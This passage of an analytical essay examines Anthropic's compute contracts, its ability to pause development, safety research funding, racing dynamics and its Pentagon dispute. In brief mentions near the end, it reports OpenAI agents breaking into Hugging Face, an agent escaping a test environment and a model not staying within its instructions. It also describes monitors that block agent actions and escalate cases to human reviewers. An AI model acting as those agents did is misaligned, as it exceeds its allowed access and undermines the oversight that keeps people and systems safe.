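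Published totals for these contracts differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly because they include different things. Yeni Şafak reports the smallest, $417 billion, which it says Anthropic has committed to since late 2025 and must pay regardless of business conditions. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) adds the TPUs reserved for 2028–2031, for a total of $542–567 billion.

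Reuters' total of $518 billion covered six suppliers, and Anthropic described about 80% of it as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The draft amounts for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom make up that 80%, at $414 billion. The rest of the total was for AMD and SpaceX, whose deal was then worth up to $84.5 billion.

Tom's Hardware counted every deal named in the October prospectus, including the maximum for SpaceX and the reserved TPUs, and got $782 billion to $807 billion. Anthropic published a total a week later and soon raised it to $900.9 billion, even though it leaves out AMD and the reserved TPUs, which have no fixed price. The other contracts in the table come to about $648 billion at most, so at least $250 billion must be for commitments not listed there. Data-centre leases probably explain some of this, including a $19 billion lease in Kentucky. Mint estimates that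 the deals without a fixed price are worth another $150 billion to $175 billion, which would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

Anthropic's ability to slow down depends more on when its compute payments fall due than on their $900.9 billion total. It owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Payments after the first year therefore average about $117 billion a year until 2031. The other half falls due over the following 15 years, and Anthropic may never pay all of it on the present terms. Corey Quinn, an economist at the cloud-cost company Duckbill, told CNBC that renegotiation of the ten-year Amazon contract was "almost a certainty", Mint reported.

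### Borrowing that depends on growth

Anthropic has little ordinary bank debt, but lenders already treat it as somewhat risky. Its credit rating is BB+, one notch below investment grade, and its junior debt (repaid after its other debts in a bankruptcy) yields around 8.5%, according to Mowshowitz. It also has a $14.8 billion credit facility.

Suppliers provide much of the other financing, and some of it gets more expensive if growth is slower than expected. Under a March 2026 deal, Anthropic can cover some of its Broadcom lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes. Anthropic pays 9% interest if it meets certain revenue conditions and 13% if it misses them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). On the full $42 billion, missing them would cost an extra $1.7 billion a year. Broadcom could then also convert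 the notes into shares at 15% below the market price, which would dilute the other shareholders more. A pause that held revenue down could trigger both penalties, whatever Anthropic's reason for pausing.

Other financing depends on the delivery of compute. Cape Fear Advisors notes that Amazon's credit facility opens as Amazon meets delivery milestones, so Anthropic can borrow more as it takes on more capacity. Google has promised to pay the remaining rent or a termination fee on the Kentucky site if Anthropic becomes insolvent. In a separate $63 billion arrangement, banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. Broadcom has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses, up to about $43 billion, if Anthropic stops paying.

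These guarantees protect landlords and lenders, but Anthropic would still be in default. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, warned that the guarantees may reduce the risk to each lender while concentrating it in the financial system. Anthropic says money from the listing could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and sources of funding. Shareholders can't demand their money back if revenue stalls, so a company that might want to pause is safer selling shares than borrowing from suppliers.

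### What a company could pause

An AI company that says it has paused may have stopped a training run, held back a finished model, stopped its own staff from using a model, or cut off customers. Its minimum payments to suppliers stay the same in every case, but the effects on revenue vary widely.

Stopping a training run doesn't reduce sales at first, because customers keep using the existing models. The company loses sales months later, when its next model is late and competitors have released theirs. The Indian Express (2026) reported that in 2026 Anthropic delayed the initial training of one advanced model by more than a month to protect it better against theft.

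A company that holds back a finished model has already paid to train it and gives up the sales it would have made in the meantime. Its researchers may still use the model to build the next one, so a delayed release can protect the public from misuse without slowing AI development.

Stopping internal use, by contrast, slows research while customers notice nothing and keep paying. According to Mint's account of the prospectus, Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, so engineers would have to do much more themselves. The commercial cost would come later, as work on products and future models slowed.

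Cutting off all customers would cost Anthropic about $184 million a day in revenue at its third-quarter pace. Suspending one or two models costs much less because many customers can switch to another Claude model. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in June 2026, yet its revenue more than doubled that quarter and rose again in the next.

The contracts discourage a training pause mainly because pausing would save little money. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use. If Anthropic rented all of its compute by the hour, halting that work would save about $1 billion a month. Under contracts with fixed minimums, halting it saves almost nothing, and another training run on chips that Anthropic has already paid for looks nearly free.

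### How long Anthropic could go without growing

Suppose a pause stops Anthropic's growth for six months. It first put its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% from the quarter before. Two more quarters of such growth would bring in $24.4 billion and then $35.3 billion. If revenue stays at $16.8 billion instead, Anthropic loses about $26 billion in sales. (The final third-quarter figure was slightly higher, which would make the loss about $27 billion.)

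The company held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and about the same in September. In the listing it sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, for $79 billion, and its business partners agreed to buy another $26 billion worth. The total is about $237 billion before fees, nine times the lost sales.

Besides losing sales, Anthropic would still have to pay its suppliers and staff. This estimate assumes that it pays the $70.7 billion for the first year in equal instalments and buys no other compute. Its other operating costs were about $5.7 billion in the third quarter, excluding the charge for matching donations. Without growth, it would take in $33.6 billion over six months and spend about $47 billion. That would leave a deficit of about $13 billion, compared with a surplus of around $13 billion with growth, and it would still hold $224 billion.

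A six-month stall is therefore nowhere near enough to bankrupt the company. Longer and deeper ones look like this, if other costs stay at $23 billion a year and compute payments rise to $117 billion a year from October 2027:

| Annual revenue from October 2026 | Cash after one year | Cash runs out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat at $67bn | $211bn | summer 2030 |
| Half of that | $177bn | spring 2029 |
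| None | $143bn | autumn 2028 |

Amodei had warned that a company that bought too much compute could go bankrupt if it was off by a year in the rate of growth. By this calculation, Anthropic could be off by a year and keep most of its cash. Without the money from the listing, its cash in the flat case would run out about 17 months sooner.

The dates are rough. Payments may rise faster than an even schedule implies, and the example leaves out AMD and the reserved TPUs, which could add more than $150 billion. However, Anthropic could leave the SpaceX deal in mid-2027. If the payment schedule counts that deal in full, leaving would save up to about $90 billion, enough to keep the company solvent past 2030 in the flat case. Anthropic could also cut staff costs, and it would pay less in fees to sales partners if it sold less. But lenders and investors would react long before the money ran out,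 so the company would have less time to act than the table suggests.

The investor Michael Burry is much more pessimistic. He calculated that revenue must grow at least 11.6% a month through 2027 for Anthropic to meet its commitments, according to Asianet Newsable's *How Will Anthropic Fund Its Massive $900B Spending Commitment*. That would take the run rate from $67 billion in September 2026 to roughly $350 billion by the end of 2027. In the example, compute and other costs average $140 billion a year from late 2027, so Anthropic could break even by roughly doubling its revenue. Burry may expect other costs to grow quickly too, but the published payment schedule alone doesn't require such fast growth.

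### Money or competitors

Competitors are therefore a bigger obstacle than suppliers to a pause of six months or a year. Anthropic's growth slowed from 145% to 45% in the third quarter, and Mowshowitz thinks this was partly because OpenAI's Astra was strong and customers disliked several Claude models. Growth could slow like this again without a pause, but a pause would make it more likely, because most customers pay by usage and can move to another developer within days.

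Anthropic might lose little revenue if every developer paused at once, but it could lose half or more if it paused alone. The size of the loss would depend on competition, and how long Anthropic could sustain it would depend on the contracts. This is consistent with Anthropic's stated position. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

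The contracts matter more if a pause lasts several years. By 2028 Anthropic will owe much more each year than it does now, and it will have signed those contracts assuming that revenue keeps rising. Its suppliers would then have a strong interest in its growth, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft account for 31% of its contractual obligations. But they also have reasons not to push it into bankruptcy. Google expects to own about 13% of the company, and would probably rather accept later payments than lose both a large customer and the value of its stake.

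Some people claim that the whole economy now depends on AI companies not slowing down. Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic, quoted in The Week's *Anthropic: The ‘responsible’ AI company?*, accuses the industry of holding everyone "hostage" with such warnings. A sudden halt could hurt suppliers and lenders who have built data centres for Anthropic. That is a reason to plan for a pause when writing the contracts, by including more exit rights like those in the SpaceX deal. Anthropic would probably have to pay for these rights, since short-term compute already costs it significantly more than compute under its long-term agreements.

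### Using the idle compute for safety research

On a more optimistic view, booked compute could make a pause useful. If Anthropic stopped training more capable models, it could give those chips to researchers who study how models work, test them for dangerous behaviour or develop better safeguards. Tom's Hardware reports that the company runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and has software that distributes work across several makers' chips. If training, research and internal use took the same share of compute in the third quarter as in the first half, they used about $6.5 billion of it. Moving a tenth of that to safety research would provide $650 million of compute in three months, at little extra cost.

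This works best when Anthropic pauses training but keeps serving customers, because their payments still cover its bills. If it also stopped serving them, it would have even more compute for research but would have to pay its bills from savings. If Anthropic paused because it could not safely use a model even internally, its researchers could not freely experiment on that model.

Safety researchers might also struggle to use so much compute at short notice. Studying an existing model generally takes far less compute than training a new one, and some of the largest safety experiments require training runs that a strict pause would forbid. A company might recover some money by renting out the rest, if its contracts allow it. TPUs would be harder to rent out than Nvidia's chips because fewer companies can use them, as Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA pointed out when discussing Broadcom's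 guarantees. Renting out compute could also defeat the purpose of the pause, since the most likely customers are other AI developers.

During a pause, Anthropic could shift the compute it has already booked to safety research, but the contracts don't give it a reason to do so. It could instead use the same chips for experiments that make the next model more capable, which would bring in more revenue once the pause ended. Outsiders couldn't check which it had chosen, because Anthropic does not disclose how it divides compute between training, research and serving customers.

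## What does the mission get from commercial growth?

Anthropic has published one measurement of how it divides its research compute. In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety work. The founders expect commercial success to bring more than compute for researchers. They have promised to give away most of their wealth, and they hope a successful Anthropic will lead its rivals to act more safely.

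### Safety's share of the compute

The 6% comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post. Safety work here includes interpretability, tests of dangerous behaviour, and alignment (research on making AI systems act as their makers intend), according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). The percentage excludes compute used to serve customers, so safety's share of all Anthropic's compute is lower. Safety's share was about 12% where AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) led the research.

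The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* reported that Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a stricter definition, which would give a lower number. It counts all research that makes models more capable as capability work, even if the research also makes them safer. Research that mostly helps safety but also makes Claude a better product would apparently count as safety work under Anthropic's definition and as capability work under Dean and Larsen's.

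Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If the July week was typical, and if Anthropic's category covers about the same work as that estimate, the 6% for safety research came to around $350 million in those six months, or 2% of revenue. At the third quarter's pace, safety research would get about $130 million of compute a month, slightly more than Anthropic raised in its first funding round.

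Growth has given safety researchers far more compute than a small laboratory could buy, but it has given capability researchers nearly 16 times as much as safety researchers. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on research compute and gives 20% of it to safety, then grows until it spends $20 billion and gives 6%. Its spending on safety compute rises sixfold, from $200 million to $1.2 billion, while its spending on capability compute rises more than twentyfold, from $800 million to $18.8 billion.

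A larger company helps safety research if the list of questions is fixed, because researchers can answer them sooner. But if every more capable model brings new dangers and leaves less time to study them, safety could be falling behind even as its budget grows. Anthropic's founding argument, that the worst dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, points to the second possibility. Nobody can tell from a single week whether safety's share of the company's resources has been rising or falling.

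Compute is also an imperfect measure of effort. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caveat that some safety research depends more on people than on chips. A figure for total safety spending would help, but according to Hindustan Times, Anthropic gave none in its draft prospectus and told investors that the returns are unclear.

Growth gives safety researchers large deployments of agents to study, as well as the models themselves. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Monitoring software checked each action before the agent took it, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A second system reviewed the records afterwards and sent about 50 urgent cases a week to human reviewers. A small laboratory couldn't test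 oversight on this scale. But the agents also speed up the development of more capable models, so Anthropic is partly studying a problem that its own growth has made more urgent.

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) measures the company's progress against five aims, the first of which is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". The results so far fall well short of that aim. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", or AI far more capable than people (quoted in Davis, *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*). He added that the company was "not clearly on track" to solve it. More compute may help find a plan, but nobody knows how much it would take.

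### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to working out, over four years, how to control AI much smarter than people. It set up a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported the same month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team never got close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

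The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because the 20% was a share of the compute OpenAI had in 2023. If a developer's compute triples every year, 20% of its first-year capacity is less than 7% of its capacity in the second year and about 2% in the third. OpenAI could have kept its promise while the share of its compute used for safety fell nearly every month.

Anthropic's 6% is a measurement of what it used, so it isn't directly comparable to the 20% that OpenAI promised. But a measurement isn't a commitment, and Anthropic could cut safety's share next year without breaking a promise. The OpenAI case suggests that a promised minimum means little without regular measurement, since the public learned of the shortfall mainly from people who had left or were willing to talk to reporters.

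Leike's team was short of chips while OpenAI's revenue and compute were growing fast, which counts against the assumption that safety researchers automatically benefit when their employer grows. Leike moved to Anthropic within weeks to continue the same research. This is a modest point in favour of having a second large developer, because a researcher who loses an argument at one can take the work to the other.

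### What the donations could pay for

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The company matches shares that employees pledge to charity, and about half of the staff take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. Before the listing, Anthropic promised another 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. It says about 20% of its shares are now set aside for public benefit in some form.

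At the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 20% of the company would be worth about $193 billion, and the fund's 5% about $48 billion. The fund's stake alone could pay for about thirty years of safety compute at the third-quarter rate. These are paper values, and selling so many shares quickly would push the price down, but the sums are still very large by the standards of safety research.

Some of the pledges are more binding than others. The founders' 80% seems to depend on them keeping their word. The matching programme already costs the company money and accounts for the charge of about $2 billion in the third quarter. The fund needed shareholders' approval, and the board can choose whether to add a further 2% of the shares each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline, as dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Commits 5% Stake To New Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reported. Anthropic wholly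 owns the fund, so it controls where the money goes, although it has ruled out lobbying and political donations.

Very little of this money is earmarked for safety. Anthropic says the fund might, for example, donate to nonprofits, make payments to particular groups of people, or help workers affected by AI. The company has separately committed $200 million to research and projects on AI and jobs. Amodei also cited inequality in arguing for the founders' pledge, writing that the thing to worry about was "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", as quoted by Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*. Sharing the gains from AI is part of Anthropic's stated purpose, but it doesn't make the models safer.

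Some of the employees' donations will probably go to outside safety groups, since many early employees cared about such work before they joined. It is unclear how much these groups have received so far, but it is unlikely to be a large part of the total because most of the shares were hard to sell before the listing. If the donations become large, groups that depend on gifts of Anthropic shares may hesitate to criticise Anthropic.

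They also tie funding for good causes to the share price. Suppose the baseline valuation is $1 trillion, making the fund's 5% worth $50 billion. If the valuation rises 50% to $1.5 trillion and the board adds the extra 2%, the fund more than doubles to $105 billion. A pause that frightened investors would shrink it. Directors deciding on such a pause could sincerely tell themselves that it would hurt the poor.

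Anthropic also uses the same shares to pay its staff. It now asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero, according to an Axios report that Fore cites. One candidate admitted disliking the idea. Valuable shares help Anthropic hire good safety researchers, but they also attract people who come mainly for the shares, which has reportedly worried Amodei.

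### A race to the top

Anthropic's most ambitious claim is that it makes other companies safer. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". If Anthropic adopts a safety practice and still wins customers, its rivals can no longer say the practice costs too much, and their own employees, customers and regulators begin to expect it of them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he described the company as a "side-by-side experiment" and pointed to its early work on interpretability.

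The argument that Anthropic can influence competitors by example depends on its commercial success, because a large competitor has no need to follow a company with few customers. Confirming the argument would require evidence that a rival adopted one of Anthropic's practices for reasons traceable to Anthropic, and kept it when it became expensive.

Safety frameworks are the best example of what the mission gets from commercial growth. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards required for different capabilities. OpenAI published a similar document in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Sixteen companies then promised at a summit in Seoul to write their own, and in 2025 California required the largest developers to have such frameworks.

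The order of events fits Anthropic's claim, but others were pushing for the same thing. The nonprofit now called METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, helped develop the idea and urged several companies to adopt it. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. Anthropic probably sped up adoption by going first, since it is easier to ask a company for something a competitor has already done, but it is unclear by how much.

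If rivals follow Anthropic's example when it tightens its safety rules, they may also follow it when it loosens them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. The second of the five aims in the Public Benefit Report is for safety to become "a universal practice backstopped by law", which suggests that Anthropic doesn't expect example alone to be enough.

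A more recent case is outside evaluation. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI's report *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The link to Anthropic is direct here, because Altman was responding to Amodei. But so far both companies have only made promises. Altman's will count for much more once evaluators are working inside OpenAI and have published findings OpenAI would have preferred to keep quiet.

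The first extensive outside review of Anthropic shows how much depends on the terms. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the researchers internal data, test scores of unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, defended this on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable concern, and it also means that outsiders must largely take METR's word for its findings. (The review began before Anthropic's promise in September and was separate from it.)

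OpenAI probably welcomed evaluators as much out of fear as because of Anthropic's example. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Altman called this "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally", according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*. The same week, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. Nearly half of them worked at Anthropic, but OpenAI's chief scientist also signed, and both companies endorsed the statement.

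### The racing argument

The opposite worry is that another strong competitor makes everyone less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this worry as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability *s*.

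A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At *e* = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *g*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − *g*. The second team's payoff is then about *s* − *g*, compared with (1 − *e*) × *s* if it lets the leader win, so it does better by overtaking whenever *s* is greater than *g*/*e*. The leader therefore can't choose a safety level above *g*/*e* without losing the race. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.4 ahead can have at most a 40% chance of avoiding disaster, and one that is 0.1 ahead can have at most 10%.

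If the teams don't know even their own capabilities, each settles on a safety level equal to the maximum capability divided by the product of *e* and the number of teams, capped at 1 (full safety). The table shows the results when the maximum capability and *e* are both 1.

| Number of teams | Chance of avoiding disaster, capabilities unknown | Average chance, all capabilities known |
| --- | --- | --- |
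| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 33% | 25% |
| 5 | 20% | 17% |

More teams make disaster more likely. Surprisingly, so does knowing more about the competition, which means openness does not always help. A team that knows it is a close second has a strong reason to cut corners.

The model counts against Anthropic's founding decision. If the leader has a capability of 0.9 and the second team has 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 40%. If a new team then enters with 0.8, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and the chance of avoiding disaster falls to 10%. If the new team enters with 1.0 instead, it takes the lead, but the gap is still 0.1. To make the world safer than it was before, the new team would need a capability above 1.3, which is a lead of more than 0.4.

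Anthropic has a point, though, when it says that "you can't do safety from second place", a remark Nathan Calvin criticizes it for in the exchange Mowshowitz covers. In the model, only the winner's safety level matters, so a careful team that loses does nothing to reduce the risk.

The real industry differs from the theoretical model in important ways. Developers release new AI models every few months and can watch what their rivals do, so no single choice settles everything. Several companies' AI models are in use at once, and the second-best can also do harm. Most importantly, the theoretical model assumes that safety work always slows developers down, and the race to the top depends on this being partly false. If businesses prefer an AI model that follows instructions reliably and doesn't leak their data, some safety work helps a developer win. Preventing rare catastrophes is harder to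 sell, because a customer may never notice the difference.

There is good evidence that competition has led companies to hurry. Bloomberg reported that Google released its chatbot Bard in March 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT became popular, even though an employee who tested Bard had called it a "pathological liar". In 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. Anthropic can hardly be blamed for Google's haste, since it held back a strong model in 2022 and OpenAI set off the rush anyway.

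That early restraint had ended by March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3, a model it believed was noticeably better than anything else available. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models is "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". Anthropic and OpenAI each released a new model on 22 September 2026.

The record on spending is less clear. In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's commitments to data centres at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Anthropic's purchase commitments were $55 billion at the end of that year, so OpenAI was not trying to catch up with Anthropic. Anthropic had underestimated how much compute it needed, and it then took on hundreds of billions of dollars of new commitments in less than a year. Until 2026 the pressure seems to have come mostly from OpenAI. Now that Anthropic is comparable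 in size, and was worth more than OpenAI in May, each company is likely to put pressure on the other.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. It proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination of pace across the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic took on only the first by itself. Amodei wanted to achieve the slowdown without giving up companies' commercial advantage or America's lead in AI, according to Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה*.

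The racing model helps explain why the plan calls for joint slowing. If every team raises its safety level by 0.3, the ranking stays the same and the winner is 30 percentage points less likely to cause a disaster. A leader acting alone can slow down only as far as its lead allows. If it is just 0.1 ahead and raises its safety level by 0.3, it drops behind and a less careful team wins. Anthropic had made a similar case in June, arguing for a verifiable way to slow or pause frontier development so that society and alignment research could keep up, The Decoder reported.

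A joint slowdown need not reduce revenue much, at least at first. Dean and Larsen give a hypothetical example of a developer that uses 66% of its compute to improve its models and 19% to serve customers. When it slows down, it uses 20% to improve its models, which then improve more slowly, and 51% to serve customers. Investors were still worried, and the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $600 billion in value in the two trading days after the essay. It recovered partly because Amodei and Altman stressed that their companies would not invest less.

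Coordination works only if each company can check that the others are complying. Anthropic thinks compute could help because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every job on their chips, publish how they divided their compute, perhaps every two weeks, and let an outside auditor check the figures. They concede that a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but estimate that extra checks could keep the error to about 6%. That is probably accurate enough to tell a company that has slowed down from one that hasn't, although it would reveal little about a safety share as small as Anthropic's.

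Other companies and the US government gave the plan a mixed reception. President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Altman and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that companies would pace themselves. The government's response matters because an agreement between competitors to hold back their products may break antitrust law unless a government approves it.

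Critics reply that Anthropic gave up nothing by making the appeal and that the timing was convenient. The company was about to list its shares, and an analysis from Fudan University notes that observers have linked the company's call for a slowdown to the story it tells investors. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thinks the largest developers could use their reputation for caution to shut out smaller rivals. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's AI testing centre, complains that the companies are writing their own auditing standards instead of asking for more official oversight.

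Anthropic's conduct since the essay gives the critics some support. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later and Claude Sonnet 5.5 the week after that. In November METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). According to Globaia's summary, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and it guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the speedup. METR did its review between August and October, so most of the acceleration happened before Amodei's appeal. The finding shows how fast Anthropic was moving when it asked everyone to slow down, but it doesn't show that Anthropic broke a promise.

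OpenAI went further on its own in September, when it paused training of its most capable models after an agent escaped a test environment, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did not reliably stay within its instructions. OpenAI's agents had caused more trouble than Anthropic's, so it had more reason to stop. But its pause makes it harder to argue that no leading developer can act alone, even for a while.

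A company can call for a joint slowdown while continuing to race without being hypocritical, just as someone can support a higher tax without volunteering to pay extra. But a company that wants to slow down and is held back by fear of its rivals behaves, for now, exactly like one that only says it wants to. Anthropic could survive a six-month stall, which weakens this excuse somewhat, although it might lose customers and struggle to win them back.

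Anthropic could make its position easier to test by stating in advance how far it would cut capability research if OpenAI and Google did the same, and what evidence of their cuts it would accept. In its September post, it said only that it "would expect these numbers to shift" if the industry coordinated.

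## Has Anthropic kept its safety commitments when they were expensive?

Several times between July 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic had to choose between standing by something it had said about safety and pursuing money or market position. These choices are better evidence of its priorities than its proposals for the whole industry are. Some of the earlier statements were written policy and others were only views Amodei had expressed, and departing from written policy was more serious.

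### Investment from the Gulf

On 20 July 2025 Amodei told staff in a Slack message that Anthropic would seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He conceded that this would enrich "dictators", but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". WIRED obtained the message, and The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes it.

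Anthropic had no written policy against taking the money, but Amodei had argued that democracies should "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world". Anthropic had also turned down Saudi investment on national security grounds, according to a CNBC report cited by The American Bazaar.

Amodei thought the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest, as quoted in *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025). Anthropic could not have taken anything like that much, because at its valuation of $61.5 billion that spring, investors who put in $100 billion would have owned more than 60% of the company. But even a tenth of that sum would have been nearly three times what it had raised in March.

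He said that without this capital it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". He wanted "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment", which would leave Anthropic in control of its own decisions. Anthropic's later funding announcements list the Qatar Investment Authority among the investors in the September 2025 round, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, among the firms that co-led the February 2026 round.

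The unflattering explanation is that Anthropic refused authoritarian governments' money while it could afford to, and stopped refusing when it couldn't. Amodei comes close to saying so in his message. A purely financial stake is arguably compatible with democracies setting the terms for AI, because it gives investors no control over the models. But if Anthropic does good mainly by being at the frontier, his reasoning can justify giving up almost any principle that makes staying there harder.

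### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

Anthropic took a much bigger commercial risk in its dispute with the Pentagon. It held a $200 million contract and was the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The Pentagon started using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. That September, the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. That account comes from a court petition described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

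Amodei argued that models were not yet reliable enough to control weapons on their own and that mass surveillance of Americans was incompatible with democratic values.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. Trump also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In early March Hegseth formally designated the company a "supply chain risk". His department then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

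The contract was small. Even if the Pentagon had spent all $200 million in one year, that would have been about 1.4% of Anthropic's run rate that month. The threat was far larger, because Hegseth first said that military contractors would have to cut all commercial ties with the company, as Fortune (2026) reported. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are military contractors, and their marketplaces handled about half of Anthropic's sales. Amazon and Google also supplied much of its compute. The formal notice was narrower, but for a week before it came, Anthropic did not know how much business it might lose, and the company kept both bans.

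If the dispute was a personal and political feud, that could explain why the government's response was so harsh, but not why Anthropic refused terms that would probably have ended it. The Information reported that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called Amodei a "liar" with a "God-complex". Amodei sent employees a 1,600-word memo attacking OpenAI and its chief executive, and after it leaked he apologised for calling OpenAI's staff "gullible". Refusing the Pentagon may also have helped Anthropic with its own staff and with customers who worry about surveillance.

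Two courts have since reached different conclusions, partly because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one designation. The law behind it covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and she found that it did not apply to a supplier openly enforcing the limits in its contract. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

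In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The law behind it covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. He wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had aimed the law at foreign saboteurs, not at an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

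On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026), so the case was still open when Anthropic's shares began trading the next day.

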